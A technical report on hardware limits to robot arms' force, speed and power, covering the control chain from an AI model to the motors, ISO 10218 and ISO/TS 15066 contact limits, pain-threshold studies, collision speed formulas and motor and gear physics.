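# Hardware force, speed and power limits that robot software cannot override

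## What lies between a robot's AI model and its motors

A robot arm is a row of stiff segments joined by motors, which a computer controls. Older robots follow a program written step by step, but in laboratories, factories and lately some homes, the computer may run an AI model that has learned its movements from recorded examples. Robots that work near people also have limits on their force and speed. Some of these limits are set in ordinary software. Others come from the size of the motors, the gearing and the weight of the arm, or from a separate safety circuit that can cut the motors' power.

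Suppose the owner of such an arm loads a different model onto it and deletes the guardrail, the software that checks the model's plans and refuses dangerous ones before the arm carries them out. Downloadable models have made such swaps ordinary. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that can run a ready-made model in fewer than 40 lines of code. The new model may be clumsier than the old one, or somebody may have trained it to do harm. What still limits the arm?

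### One command, from the model to the link

To put a cup on a shelf, a robot arm's model takes in camera images and the current joint angles and outputs a short sequence of target positions, called an action chunk. In the set-up that Cadene and colleagues describe, the model can run on a more powerful computer elsewhere and send its chunks over a network to a controller at the robot, which works through them at a fixed rate. This split helps because large models are slow, and the arm can keep moving through queued targets while the model computes the next ones. On a high-end consumer graphics card, a small model took about 5 milliseconds per prediction, while one with 3.5 billion parameters took about 209, which is fewer than five predictions a second.

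The guardrail, if there is one, comes next. It is an ordinary program that inspects the plan and either passes it on or blocks it. The layers beneath it work just as well without it, because the target angles they receive include no record of approval. Those layers don't depend on a particular model either. In *Running Next-Generation LeRobot Policies using lerobot-robot-ros2-zenoh SDK*, developers tried four different downloadable models on the same ROBOTIS robot arm through one standard interface.

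Below the guardrail, the motion controller turns target positions into a torque command for each joint, torque being the twist that a motor exerts. Many times a second, it compares the joint's actual angle with the target and raises or lowers the command. The command then goes to the motor drive, the power electronics that convert it into current in the motor's windings. This current produces the torque.

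A small electric motor spins fast but produces little torque, or twisting force. Gears reduce the speed and increase the torque. In an invented example, an arm's shoulder motor turns at about 1,900 revolutions a minute with a torque of 0.3 newton-metres. Gears with a ratio of 100 to 1 reduce the speed to 19 revolutions a minute and, ignoring friction, raise the torque to 30 newton-metres. The last layer is the link, the stiff segment that the gears turn. If the link is half a metre long, its tip moves at about 1 metre per second and can push with about 60 newtons.

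On cheap arms, several of these layers share one small case. The cheapest arm that Cadene and colleagues list costs about €225 in parts. Their library connects directly to the electronics of hobby servos, which combine a motor, gears, a drive and a simple controller.

Industrial arms usually have one more computer, the safety controller, which is outside this chain. It reads the positions and speeds of the joints and compares them with a few stored limits. When a reading passes a limit, the controller stops the arm, if necessary through a drive function called safe torque off, which removes the power the motor needs to produce torque.

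```
model -> guardrail -> motion controller -> motor drive -> motor -> gears -> link

^                             |

| cuts power  position, speed |

+--- safety controller <------+
```

The power cut happens below the model, the guardrail and the motion controller, so no command from them can drive the motor afterwards. But cutting power does not counteract gravity or stop the motion the arm already has. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, added rules on this. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) lists among the additions a requirement to keep the arm in a safe position when power fails and explicit treatment of gravity and stored energy.

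### Force, torque, speed, energy and power

How strong or dangerous a robot is depends on five quantities, each of which limits a different way the robot can hurt someone. The invented arm has a figure for each.

Force is how hard the arm pushes, and the 60 newtons at its tip are about the weight of a six-kilogram bag. Limiting force limits the harm from clamping, where the arm pins a hand against a table and the hand cannot get away (quasi-static contact). The area of contact matters too, because a force of 60 newtons that feels like a firm shove across a whole palm may break the skin if applied by the corner of a metal bracket. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that limits on pressure, which is force per unit of area, matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while limits on force usually govern broad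 contact with the arm itself or with padding.

Torque is force multiplied by distance from the joint. The arm's 30 newton-metres give 60 newtons at the tip, half a metre from the shoulder, but 300 newtons at 10 centimetres. Torque therefore limits how hard the arm can pinch close to a joint, such as when a finger is caught where two links fold together. Measuring force only at the tip would understate the force 10 centimetres from the shoulder fivefold.

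Whether a person can get out of a robot arm's way depends on how fast it moves. At one metre per second, a slow walking pace, the arm's tip travels 25 centimetres in the quarter of a second that a person might need to begin to react.

Speed also affects the arm's energy, which limits the harm a blow can do. A moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. If the invented arm hits like a 4-kilogram object moving at 1 metre per second, it carries 2 joules, about the same as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen 20 centimetres. At twice the speed it carries 8 joules, equivalent to a fall of 80 centimetres. In such a blow, which engineers call transient contact, the struck body part can recoil and may absorb only some of the energy. But an arm with a weak motor can still hit hard. If flesh absorbs all 2 joules while giving way by one centimetre, the average force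 is 200 newtons, more than three times the force the motor could press with at the tip.

Power is the rate at which the motor supplies energy, and equals force multiplied by speed. For this arm it is at most 60 watts. Power limits how hard and fast the arm can keep pushing a person who gives way, perhaps until the person falls. At 1 metre per second, the motor can sustain a push of at most 60 newtons. The power limit is a poor guide to clamping force, because with 200-to-1 gears the same motor can press with 120 newtons, though at half the speed.

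Limiting one quantity can leave another unchanged. Slowing the hypothetical arm to 250 millimetres per second cuts the energy of its blow to a sixteenth, about 0.13 joules, but the arm can still crush a hand against the table with a force of 60 newtons.

### Inherent and configured limits

A manufacturer can limit an arm to 250 millimetres per second in two ways, and the resulting arms might look the same in normal operation. It can build the arm with a motor and gears that cannot turn the tip any faster, whatever voltage the drive applies. Or it can build a faster arm, store the limit as a setting, and have a safety controller stop the arm when it exceeds that limit.

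The slow gearing is an *inherent limit*, which comes from the robot's physical parts and holds even when every control and safety function is ignored. The stored number is a *configured limit*, which a controller enforces and which is lower than what the hardware could do. Configured limits are very common. According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2, the 2025 standard for complete robot installations, requires a "reduced speed" function set to no more than 250 millimetres per second, though the robot may be capable of much higher speeds.

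ISO 10218-1:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, provides a test for whether a robot arm is physically limited or only set to stay within a limit. It puts industrial robots with at most 10 kilograms of moving mass, 50 newtons of force and a speed of 250 millimetres per second in Class I, and all others in Class II. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) reports that the class depends on the arm's maximum capability "without being limited by robot or safety functions". A fast arm set to move at no more than 250 millimetres per second is therefore Class II, however well the setting works.

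The rule has to ignore settings because robots in Class I may have less dependable safety electronics. Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a (lowest) to e, and according to Hartmann and colleagues the 2025 edition requires level b in Class I and level d in Class II. If a speed setting could move an arm into Class I, the electronics that enforce that setting would only have to meet the lower standard. Weak motors can justify the lower standard because they stay weak when the electronics fail.

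IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II. These robots also have inherent limits, since every motor has a maximum torque, but those limits exceed at least one of the Class I thresholds. Such a robot may depend on its settings to keep contact with people gentle.

Other kinds of limits can be sorted the same way, by asking what the arm could do if every stored number took its worst possible value. A steel block would still stop a joint that ran into it, so it is an inherent limit. A boundary set in software is a configured limit because it depends on those numbers. ISO covers mechanical and software-based limiting in separate clauses. Hartmann and colleagues interpret the new edition's vocabulary as a sign of a possible move from physical stops to limits monitored by software, which would make more of a robot's protection depend on configured limits.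 One component can have both kinds of limit. In a motor drive, a current cap entered by a technician is configured, while the current at which the drive's power supply gives out is inherent.

A robot with inherent limits within the Class I thresholds can still cause harm. Taczała (2025) points out in *Changes to ISO 10218*, a commentary from the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, that the class describes the robot's design and not its use, so even a Class I robot can be dangerous in poor working conditions. One reason is that the standard's definition of "robot" excludes the gripper or tool at the end of the arm, as Ferraro and colleagues note. A blade, for example, concentrates even a weak arm's small force on a very thin edge.

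The rule has no legal role outside industry. Both parts of ISO 10218 have been harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions, this means that a manufacturer who applies them is presumed to meet the essential safety requirements they cover. But the standard excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The same test is just as informative for a household robot, but nobody is required to classify the robot that way.

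### How much the owner controls

Which limits still hold depends heavily on how much of the robot the owner controls. From here on, this report assumes that the owner controls all the ordinary software (the model, the guardrail, the motion controller and any setting that these programs can write) but has not yet altered the safety controller or the hardware. Many industrial manufacturers keep their motion controllers closed, so this assumption deliberately gives the owner more control than they may have in practice. Any limit that holds under it does not depend on the manufacturer having kept a program secret.

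Some configured limits no longer hold under this assumption. The owner can change the maximum speed set in the motion controller, and a connected computer can overwrite the torque cap stored in the memory of many hobby servos. The configured limits in the safety controller and all the inherent limits still hold. Changing them takes other means, such as a password for the safety settings or a different set of gears.

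If software is not counted as a safeguard, the danger depends mainly on the worst sequence of commands that any model could send to the drives, and on how hard, how fast and for how long the arm could carry it out. The owner's choice of model and how well it behaves then matter little. If the arm has a safety controller, its stored limits cut that sequence short wherever they apply. Many hobby arms have no safety controller, so only the motors, gears, power supply and weight of the arm limit what it can do.

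## How much contact a body can take, and the speed limit that follows

A shove that doesn't hurt the thigh may hurt the cheek, so robot engineers set separate contact limits for each region of the body. They usually take the numbers from ISO/TS 15066 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016), a technical specification. It covers power and force limiting (PFL), which lets a robot touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) that ISO copied these limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025.

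The limits are forces and pressures, so a designer has to use basic physics to convert them into a speed. That speed depends on the robot's weight as well as the force limit.

### Measuring where pressure turns into pain

A literature review at the University of Mainz found no systematic, standardised measurements of how hard one can press on different parts of the body before it hurts. The university then took its own measurements, funded by DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 57 men and 43 women, of whom 40 worked in the metal industry.

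Each volunteer sat or stood while supports held the tested body part still. A machine pressed a plunger against one of 29 points, from the middle of the forehead to the calf. The plunger was 14 millimetres square with strongly rounded edges, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*. The force rose by 5 newtons a second at most points, and by 2 newtons a second at the temple, chewing muscle and neck muscle. The volunteer pressed a button as soon as the pressure became slightly painful, and the plunger withdrew. The team did this three times at each point.

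The median volunteer felt pain at 15 newtons on the chewing muscle, and the middle 80% of volunteers ranged from 9 to 26. On the index fingertip of the weaker hand, the median was 58 newtons and the range 35 to 102. Women's thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's, while age made little difference. Most of the variation came from differences between people rather than the method.

A thin film of sensors on the plunger also measured the pressure across its face. The corners and edges carried most of the load. At the chewing muscle, the median peak was 66 newtons per square centimetre, about eight times the pressure that 15 newtons would produce if spread evenly. The peaks are less certain than the forces because the film had no sensors at the very corners and the team had to extrapolate the values there.

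### The contact limits

ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for force and pressure, and a contact must stay within both. The pressure limits come from a study in Mainz that measured the peak pressure at which healthy adult volunteers began to feel pain. ISO set the limits at the 75th percentile of those pressures, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at a lower pressure.

The force limits come from reference values that DGUV's safety institute compiled before the Mainz study. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that the institute searched the literature and injury databases for these values and published them in a recommendation for workplaces with robots. The aim was to prevent anything worse than a minor injury such as a bruise. The limits are much higher than the forces that hurt in Mainz. At the breastbone, the least sensitive volunteer felt pain at an average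 of 133 newtons and the median volunteer at 35, whereas the force limit for the chest is 140.

The table gives the figures usually quoted from the 2016 edition for five of its twelve body regions. Anyone designing a robot should check them against the full text, which ISO sells.

| Body region | Force limit, sustained contact (N) | Peak pressure limit, sustained contact (N/cm²) | Force limit, brief contact (N) |
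|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 | 65 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 280 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 | 320 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 440 |

Where the table has a range of pressures, the limit depends on the exact point of contact. On the chest, for example, it is lower over the breastbone than over muscle.

The limits for transient contact, which in this specification lasts less than half a second, are at least twice those for sustained contact, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. The Mainz team tested only slow pressing, not blows, so this factor comes from other, older studies. The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face. Zanella and colleagues use the sustained limit for blows to these regions, as the table does for the face.

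Multiplying a pressure limit by the contact area gives a valid force limit only if the pressure is even across the contact. Zanella and colleagues recommend this calculation when the area is known, and conclude that a robot may move twice as fast if the area doubles. In the Mainz tests, however, the pressure under the plunger was very uneven. Multiplying the face limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre by the plunger's 1.9 square centimetres gives about 210 newtons, but even the least sensitive volunteer felt pain at the chewing muscle at 50 newtons.

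### From a force limit to a speed limit

The speed limit comes from a model with two masses and a spring. One mass is the robot's *effective mass*, which is the mass a person feels when the robot hits them at a given point and in a given direction. The other is the effective mass of the body part it hits, and the spring is the flesh between them.

A body part's effective mass can differ from its weight. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but Zanella and colleagues report that ISO counts it as 2 kilograms because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kilograms, the mass of a whole person, because someone standing on that leg cannot pull it back.

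When a robot of effective mass m_R moving at speed v hits a stationary body part of effective mass m_H, the robot slows down, the body part speeds up and the flesh compresses. The compression is greatest when both move at the same speed. Since their total momentum has not changed, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had on its own before the impact. The difference is ½ m v², where m combines the two masses:

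```
m = 1 / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)
```

If none of this energy turns into heat, the flesh stores all of it. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force of the blow, and solving for the speed gives the limit:

```
½ m v² = F² / (2k)
F      = v √(m k)
v_max  = F_max / √(m k)
```

(Zanella and colleagues derive the same limit, but the last form of their equation omits a square root and a factor of two.)

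For a blow to the chest, F_max is 280 newtons. ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kilograms, m is 10.9 kilograms and the speed limit is 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 metres per second. For a robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the limit is 0.93 metres per second.

In the 15-kilogram case, the flesh compresses by about 11 millimetres and stores 1.6 joules. The force peaks about 33 milliseconds after first contact, long before a person could react. Zanella and colleagues point out that the peak is the same whether the chest then springs back or stays dented. The formula uses the speed at which robot and person approach each other, so the arm's own speed limit is lower when somebody steps towards it.

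The hypothetical arm from the previous section hits like a 4-kilogram object moving at 1 metre per second. It would strike a chest with a peak force of about 300 newtons, slightly over the chest limit, and a face with almost 400 newtons, six times the face limit.

### When the body part cannot move away

A chest against a wall or a hand on a table cannot recoil, so the flesh has to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy. In the formula, the body part then has infinite mass, and m equals the robot's effective mass. The lower force limit for sustained contact applies because the arm may keep pressing. For the chest and a 15-kilogram robot, the speed limit is 140 / √(15 × 25,000), or about 0.23 metres per second, less than half the limit for a chest that is free to move.

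| Body region | Effective mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Free to recoil, 4 kg robot (m/s) | Free to recoil, 15 kg robot (m/s) | Clamped, 15 kg robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4.4 | 75 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Chest | 40 | 25 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 2 | 40 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| Hands and fingers | 0.6 | 75 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| Thighs and knees | 75 | 50 | 1.01 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

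A free hand is so light that a robot mostly knocks it aside, so the robot's own mass hardly affects the speed limit. When the hand is clamped, the limit for the 15-kilogram robot falls to a tenth of its free-hand value. Reducing the robot's mass to 4 kilograms doubles the clamped-hand limit to 0.26 metres per second.

At the common setting of 250 millimetres per second, a 15-kilogram robot would hit a clamped hand with about 265 newtons and a free face with about 126, each nearly twice the limit. Even a Class I robot, with 10 kilograms of moving mass, might exceed the face limit of 65 newtons at that speed. If its effective mass is 5 kilograms, it would hit with roughly 105 newtons.

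ISO/TS 15066 is less strict than this about clamping. According to Zanella and colleagues, it lowers the permitted force but still assumes in the calculation that the body part is free to recoil. For a hand and a 15-kilogram robot, that method allows about 0.67 metres per second, five times the clamped limit. At that speed, the peak force on a hand pinned to a table would be around 700 newtons. Zanella and colleagues found the largest differences between the two methods for the neck, arms and hands, and recommend the clamped formula wherever a body part might be unable to move.

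Neither method includes the push of the motors during the impact. An owner's software could keep the motors at full torque throughout. If a constant motor force F_m presses the arm into a clamped body part, the energy balance gives a higher peak:

```
F = F_m + √(F_m² + m_R k v²)
```

In the clamped-chest example, a motor push of 60 newtons raises the peak force from 140 newtons to about 212. The robot would have to slow from 0.23 to 0.09 metres per second to bring the peak back to 140. A speed limit that software cannot override is therefore enough only if something also limits motor force.

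Few robots can detect which part of a person they are about to hit, or whether that part could recoil. Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial installations are therefore designed for the worst case, usually contact with the face. They calculated speed limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms by ISO's estimate. The limit for a free face was 0.15 metres per second, which matches the result from the formula and figures above. If the robot could reliably detect that it would hit a less sensitive region and that the person could recoil, it could move more than ten times as fast as under the worst-case assumptions.

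### Errors in the mass and the spring

Flesh usually gives way easily at first and stiffens as it compresses, so for the same peak force and depth it stores less energy than the linear spring that the formula assumes. If the chest's resistance grew with the square of the compression and reached 280 newtons at the same 11 millimetres, the flesh would store a third less energy, and the speed limit for the 15-kilogram robot would drop from 0.54 to 0.44 metres per second. The error can go in either direction, and its size depends on how the single stiffness value was chosen.

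The robot's effective mass is at least as uncertain. ISO/TS 15066 estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts, plus the payload, wherever on the arm the contact happens. For example, the estimate for a uniform 10-kilogram bar that swings about one end is 5 kilograms at every point. Ignoring the motor, the bar's actual effective mass is 3.3 kilograms at the tip and 13.3 kilograms halfway along. The estimate is therefore too high at the tip, which makes the speed limit there stricter than necessary. At the midpoint it is too low, and for a clamped body part it would allow that point of the bar to move about 60% too fast.

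A real arm's effective mass also depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. An outstretched arm is hard to push back along its own length, because none of its joints can easily give way in that direction. Zanella and colleagues calculated the Panda's effective mass at points on a 5-centimetre grid, in 20 directions at each point. ISO's estimate gave speed limits that were 56% to 90% of the average limit from this calculation, depending on the body region. The estimate was therefore cautious on average, but Zanella and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers in which it missed hazards in certain postures.

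The formula can still be useful for comparing robots. Because the speed limit depends on the square root of mass and stiffness, a factor-of-two error in the effective mass changes the limit for a clamped body part by about 40% at most. An error in the force limit has a larger effect because the speed limit is directly proportional to the force limit.

### Pain, bruises and fractures

Pain usually begins well before injury. In 12,047 measurements, Muttray and colleagues counted 16 small bruises in 10 people, and none appeared after the first press at a point. They concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping in healthy people at the points they tested.

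The bruises give some reason for caution. One 65-year-old woman had a bruise on her pelvis after presses of only 14 and 19 newtons. Of the ten people who bruised, eight were women and five were 57 or older, although half of all the volunteers were under 32. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the pattern suggests older people may bruise more easily even if they feel pain at about the same force.

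Because a blow differs from slow pressure, DGUV later paid for impact tests. The Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation (IFF) swung a pendulum against volunteers at different points on their bodies and raised the energy until they felt slight pain. According to DGUV, the institute used impactors of several shapes and combined its results with an earlier study to derive limits for 21 body parts. Some of these limits are estimates for parts that nobody struck. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) examined whether such thresholds suited DGUV's publications and standards.

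These tests can replace the assumed factor of two with measured limits for impacts. DGUV has sent the results to the standards committees for the next revision. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a separate clinical trial, also measured the forces at which impacts become painful. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* distinguishes the onset of pain from the most pain a person is willing to bear. That maximum still depends on the person's judgement and does not show when tissue tears or bone breaks.

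Older data on serious injuries come mostly from car safety research, which usually measures the energy that a skull or a neck vertebra absorbs before it breaks. Zanella and colleagues note that these values vary less between people than pain does, but they come mainly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. They are of little use for predicting when a living person will bruise or swell. Energy also doesn't account for how concentrated a blow is. The same energy can be harmless from a foam ball and painful from a needle.

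The range between the contact limits and a broken bone is wide, and there is little data on it. An arm that exceeds the chest limit by a tenth may cause some pain or a bruise, but it would be wrong to infer a broken rib. If an arm exceeds the limit several times over, predicting the injury requires injury data because the limits cannot predict it.

### People and body parts without measurements

The Mainz volunteers were healthier than the public because Muttray and colleagues excluded pregnant women and people who took blood thinners or had clotting disorders, brittle bones, skin diseases or chronic pain. They also suspect that very anxious people did not volunteer. They warn that their results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

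Later studies have not filled this gap. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* covered adults aged 19 to 59 and excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure or asthma, among other conditions. *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values* included older adults, but only those free of pain, and measured only four points on the body. Pain thresholds may also be the wrong measure for frail people, because a bone weakened by osteoporosis can break under a load that a healthy bone would withstand, whether or not the person feels pain earlier.

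No child took part in the Mainz study, and the formula uses adult body masses. Children are also shorter, so an arm that would hit a standing adult in the thigh may hit a small child in the face, and the force limit for the thigh is almost seven times the limit for the face. A robot set up correctly for adult factory workers could therefore far exceed the limits at the same speed in a home with a toddler.

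The researchers also avoided pressing on the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, and on women's breasts because of their sensitivity. They measured the chest muscle only in men. They omitted feet because industrial workers wear safety shoes, but someone in a kitchen may be barefoot. The limit for the face comes from the chewing muscle and older injury data, so it does not establish a safe force on an eye.

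### The standing of the limits

ISO 10218-2:2025 requires whoever sets up a robot for PFL to keep contact within suitable limits. This requirement is normative, so it binds anyone who claims to follow the standard. The numerical limits are in Annex M, which is informative, meaning that it offers guidance, so an installer may use other values if there are good grounds for them. The annex in ISO/TS 15066 had the same status, and ISO said in 2016 that it expected the values to change.

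The limits apply to the complete application, including the gripper and the workpiece. Zanella and colleagues stress that under the 2025 edition, an application can be designed and validated as collaborative, but a robot on its own no longer can. ISO notes that the 2016 specification does not apply to robots outside industry, although its principles can be useful for them.

A replacement, ISO 15066-1, is in preparation. Work on it started on 23 June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of DIN, the German standards institute. It is to contain biomechanical thresholds and data for physical contact with robots and other moving machine parts. The entry lists it as an approved work item, which means a committee has taken on the project but has not yet put a draft to a vote.

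ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a related draft technical report numbered ISO/TR 21260, applies to machinery in general. Voting on the draft closed in September 2025, and ISO then referred it back to the committee. It covers only adults and contact up to the shoulders, and designers would have to prevent any contact above the shoulders.

The draft's proposed limits are much lower than those in Annex M. For sustained contact, an overview published with the draft gives 22 newtons if the contact may happen any number of times and 43 newtons if it happens to the same person at most once a day. For brief blows, the figures are 44 and 120 newtons. The limits are lower partly because the draft has one set of values for the whole body below the neck and allows for contact areas as small as 0.8 square centimetres. The 22-newton limit is also close to the force at which the most sensitive tenth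 of the Mainz volunteers felt pain at the breastbone. Applying that limit to the clamped chest and the 15-kilogram robot would reduce the permitted speed from 0.23 metres per second to less than 0.04.

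## Limits set by motors, gears and power supply

A program can command any torque, but a motor produces only as much as its windings and power supply allow. If that maximum is low enough, an arm cannot press harder than the contact limits allow, even when nothing monitors its force. Anyone with the motor's data sheet and the gear ratio can estimate the maximum.

### The most a motor can do

In a direct-current motor, torque is proportional to the current in the windings. A turning motor also works as a generator, producing a voltage that opposes the supply and grows with speed. The rest of the supply voltage drives current through the resistance of the windings. If V is the supply voltage, I the current, R the resistance, ω the speed in radians per second and k the motor's torque constant, then:

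```
torque = k I
V      = I R + k ω
```

When something holds the motor still (a stall), the current rises to V/R and the torque to kV/R. When nothing resists the motor, it speeds up to about ω = V/k, where the voltage it generates almost equals the supply voltage. Between these two points torque falls in a straight line as speed rises, so a motor never delivers its full torque at full speed.

A motor's mechanical power is the electrical power it draws minus the heat lost in its windings, or VI − I²R. It peaks at V²/4R, when the current is half the stall current, so doubling the voltage quadruples the peak power.

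A small 12-volt motor with a resistance of 2 ohms and a torque constant of 0.02 newton-metres per ampere draws 6 amperes and produces 0.12 newton-metres when stalled. It turns at 600 radians per second, or about 5,700 revolutions a minute, when unloaded. Its peak mechanical power is 18 watts. Software in the drive can lower the average voltage by switching the supply on and off thousands of times a second, but an ordinary drive cannot raise it above 12 volts.

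The limit on speed is less firm than the limit on power. Many robot joints have brushless motors, whose drives control the timing of the currents electronically. By shifting that timing, a program can partly cancel the magnets' field and spin the motor faster than V/k, but with less torque. The power limit still applies because it depends only on voltage and resistance, although the formula must account for all the windings. Copper loses about 0.4% of its resistance for each degree it cools, so the power limit is higher when the motor is cold.

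### What gears can trade

Suppose this motor drives a 0.3-metre arm through 100-to-1 gears that pass on 70% of the torque. The stalled arm pushes with 28 newtons at its tip, and the unloaded tip moves at 1.8 metres per second. A higher ratio gives more force and less speed. The product of the two stays the same:

```
stall force × no-load speed = efficiency × V² / R
```

The gear ratio, the arm's length and the torque constant all cancel out of the product of the arm's maximum force and maximum speed. For this 12-volt arm, the product is about 50 watts, which is four times the peak power at the tip because the arm never reaches both maxima at once. An arm limited to a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 0.25 metres per second has a product of at most 12.5 watts, so no gear ratio can bring the 12-volt arm within both limits. Halving the voltage cuts the product to a quarter, which is almost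 exactly enough.

| Supply voltage | Gear ratio | Stall force at the tip (N) | No-load tip speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 V | 100:1 | 28 | 1.8 |
| 12 V | 178:1 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 12 V | 720:1 | 202 | 0.25 |
| 6 V | 360:1 | 50 | 0.25 |

The 70% efficiency is an estimate, and friction changes with wear, grease and temperature. With frictionless gears, the 6-volt arm would push with 72 newtons, so a cautious designer ignores friction when calculating an arm's maximum force.

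With high gear ratios, friction in the gears and motor also makes the arm hard to push back, even with the power off. Lens (2012) recommends considering low-power motors because sensors, hardware and software can all fail. It also warns that clamping is a particular concern in joints with brakes and high gear ratios.

### Joints that add up, gravity and sudden reversals

A real arm has several joints, and their speeds can add up at the tip. Vermeulen and Wisse (2010), in *Intrinsically Safe Robot Arm*, describe a Delft University of Technology prototype designed to be unable to cause pain, whatever its software commands. They planned for a speed of 1 radian per second at each of two shoulder joints and 1.3 at the elbow. One shoulder joint alone would move the tip of the 0.8-metre arm at 0.8 metres per second, but all three joints together could move it at 1.65.

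Forces can grow much more than that when an arm is nearly straight, because a large turn of the elbow then moves the hand only slightly. Vermeulen and Wisse acknowledge this hazard but leave it for a later version. Their prototype has two segments of 0.4 metres, and they measured 2.7 newton-metres at the elbow. With the elbow 10 degrees short of straight, that torque would produce an outward push of about 77 newtons, which exceeds their limit of 50. At 5 degrees, the push would be about 155 newtons.

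Gravity adds to the force whenever the arm moves down. Vermeulen and Wisse considered a 2-kilogram mass at the end of a 0.8-metre arm. A motor needs about 16 newton-metres to hold it out horizontally. If the motor pushes downwards with the same torque, gravity doubles the total to 32 newton-metres, and the arm pushes with more than 50 newtons anywhere within 64 centimetres of the shoulder. They calculated that a motor applying 16 newton-metres from the top of the swing to the bottom would bring the mass to 9 metres per second. A real motor's torque would decrease as it sped up, but the mass would reach 5.6 metres per second from gravity alone.

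A program can also briefly exceed the stall torque by reversing the supply voltage while the motor is running at full speed. The voltage the motor generates then adds to the supply instead of opposing it, and the current can reach 2V/R. The 12-volt arm with 100-to-1 gears would draw up to 12 amperes and pull back with up to 56 newtons, if the drive and supply could deliver that much. As the arm slows, the force falls back to 28 newtons, usually within a fraction of a second. The arm cannot keep clamping at the higher force, but it could jerk someone who was holding on to it.

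### Fuses and fixed current limits

Motor torque rises with current, so limiting the current limits the force. A fuse is the simplest way to do this, but it reacts slowly. Its thin conductor melts only after excess current has heated it for long enough, and a slow-acting fuse may carry twice its rated current for several seconds or more. With a 3-ampere fuse, the 12-volt arm could press with 14 newtons indefinitely and with its full 28 newtons until the fuse melted. A fuse does nothing to soften a blow to the chest, because the force peaks within a few hundredths of a second.

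A resistor in series with the motor limits the current immediately. Adding 2 ohms halves the stall current and the force, but the unloaded arm still moves at 1.8 metres per second because almost no current flows at that speed. The resistor also wastes power as heat, which is one reason designers prefer electronic current limits. Lowering the supply voltage reduces both force and unloaded speed.

An electronic current limit can act within microseconds. If a soldered component sets the threshold, no program can change it, but a threshold stored in the drive's memory is a configured limit. If a fault disables the limiting circuit, the current can rise to V/R even with a soldered threshold, so a strict estimate of what the arm could do uses that value.

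Whitney and Hodgins explain in *A passively safe and gravity-counterbalanced anthropomorphic robot arm* that an arm which constantly holds up its own weight needs motors rated for that continuous torque. These motors can produce much more torque in short bursts before they overheat. To keep the arm safe, the designer must limit the torque electronically at the amplifier, and the arm's safety depends on that limit.

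The power supply's maximum current is a weak safeguard for an arm with many joints. Six of the example motors can draw 36 amperes in total. A 12-ampere supply would prevent them all from pushing at full strength together, but any one joint could still draw its full 6 amperes and clamp a hand with full force.

### The Class I test

A robot must meet all three criteria, for mass, speed and force, to be in Class I of ISO 10218-1:2025. Ferraro and colleagues explain that for the 10-kilogram mass limit, the manufacturer weighs the moving parts but not the fixed base. If the base moves in use, its mass counts too, so most mobile robots fall in Class II. The speed limit of 250 millimetres per second applies at the tool centre point, a reference point on the gripper or tool.

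Annex E gives the test method for the 50-newton force criterion. This annex is binding, according to KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article by a machine-safety expert at the sensor maker SICK. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the test measures the greatest clamping force downwards and sideways. The downward test matters because it includes gravity. Ferraro and colleagues do not mention a test of the outward push of a nearly straight arm, where the Delft prototype's geometry is least favourable.

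The minimum contact area is less clear. Ferraro and colleagues found that the final draft gives it as 0.5 square centimetres in one place and 1 square centimetre in another, and they asked for clarification. A 50-newton force produces twice as much pressure over the smaller area.

Ferraro and colleagues trace the figure of 50 newtons to the Mainz pain study and report that it is below the onset of pain everywhere on the body. This is hard to reconcile with the study's median of 15 newtons for the onset of pain in the chewing muscle. Fifty newtons is below the lowest contact force limit, which is 65 newtons for the face. Spread evenly over half a square centimetre, it produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, just below the face's limit of 110. A Class I robot can therefore hurt someone by pressing, though it is unlikely to do worse than bruise a healthy adult. ISO intends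 the standard for workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults.

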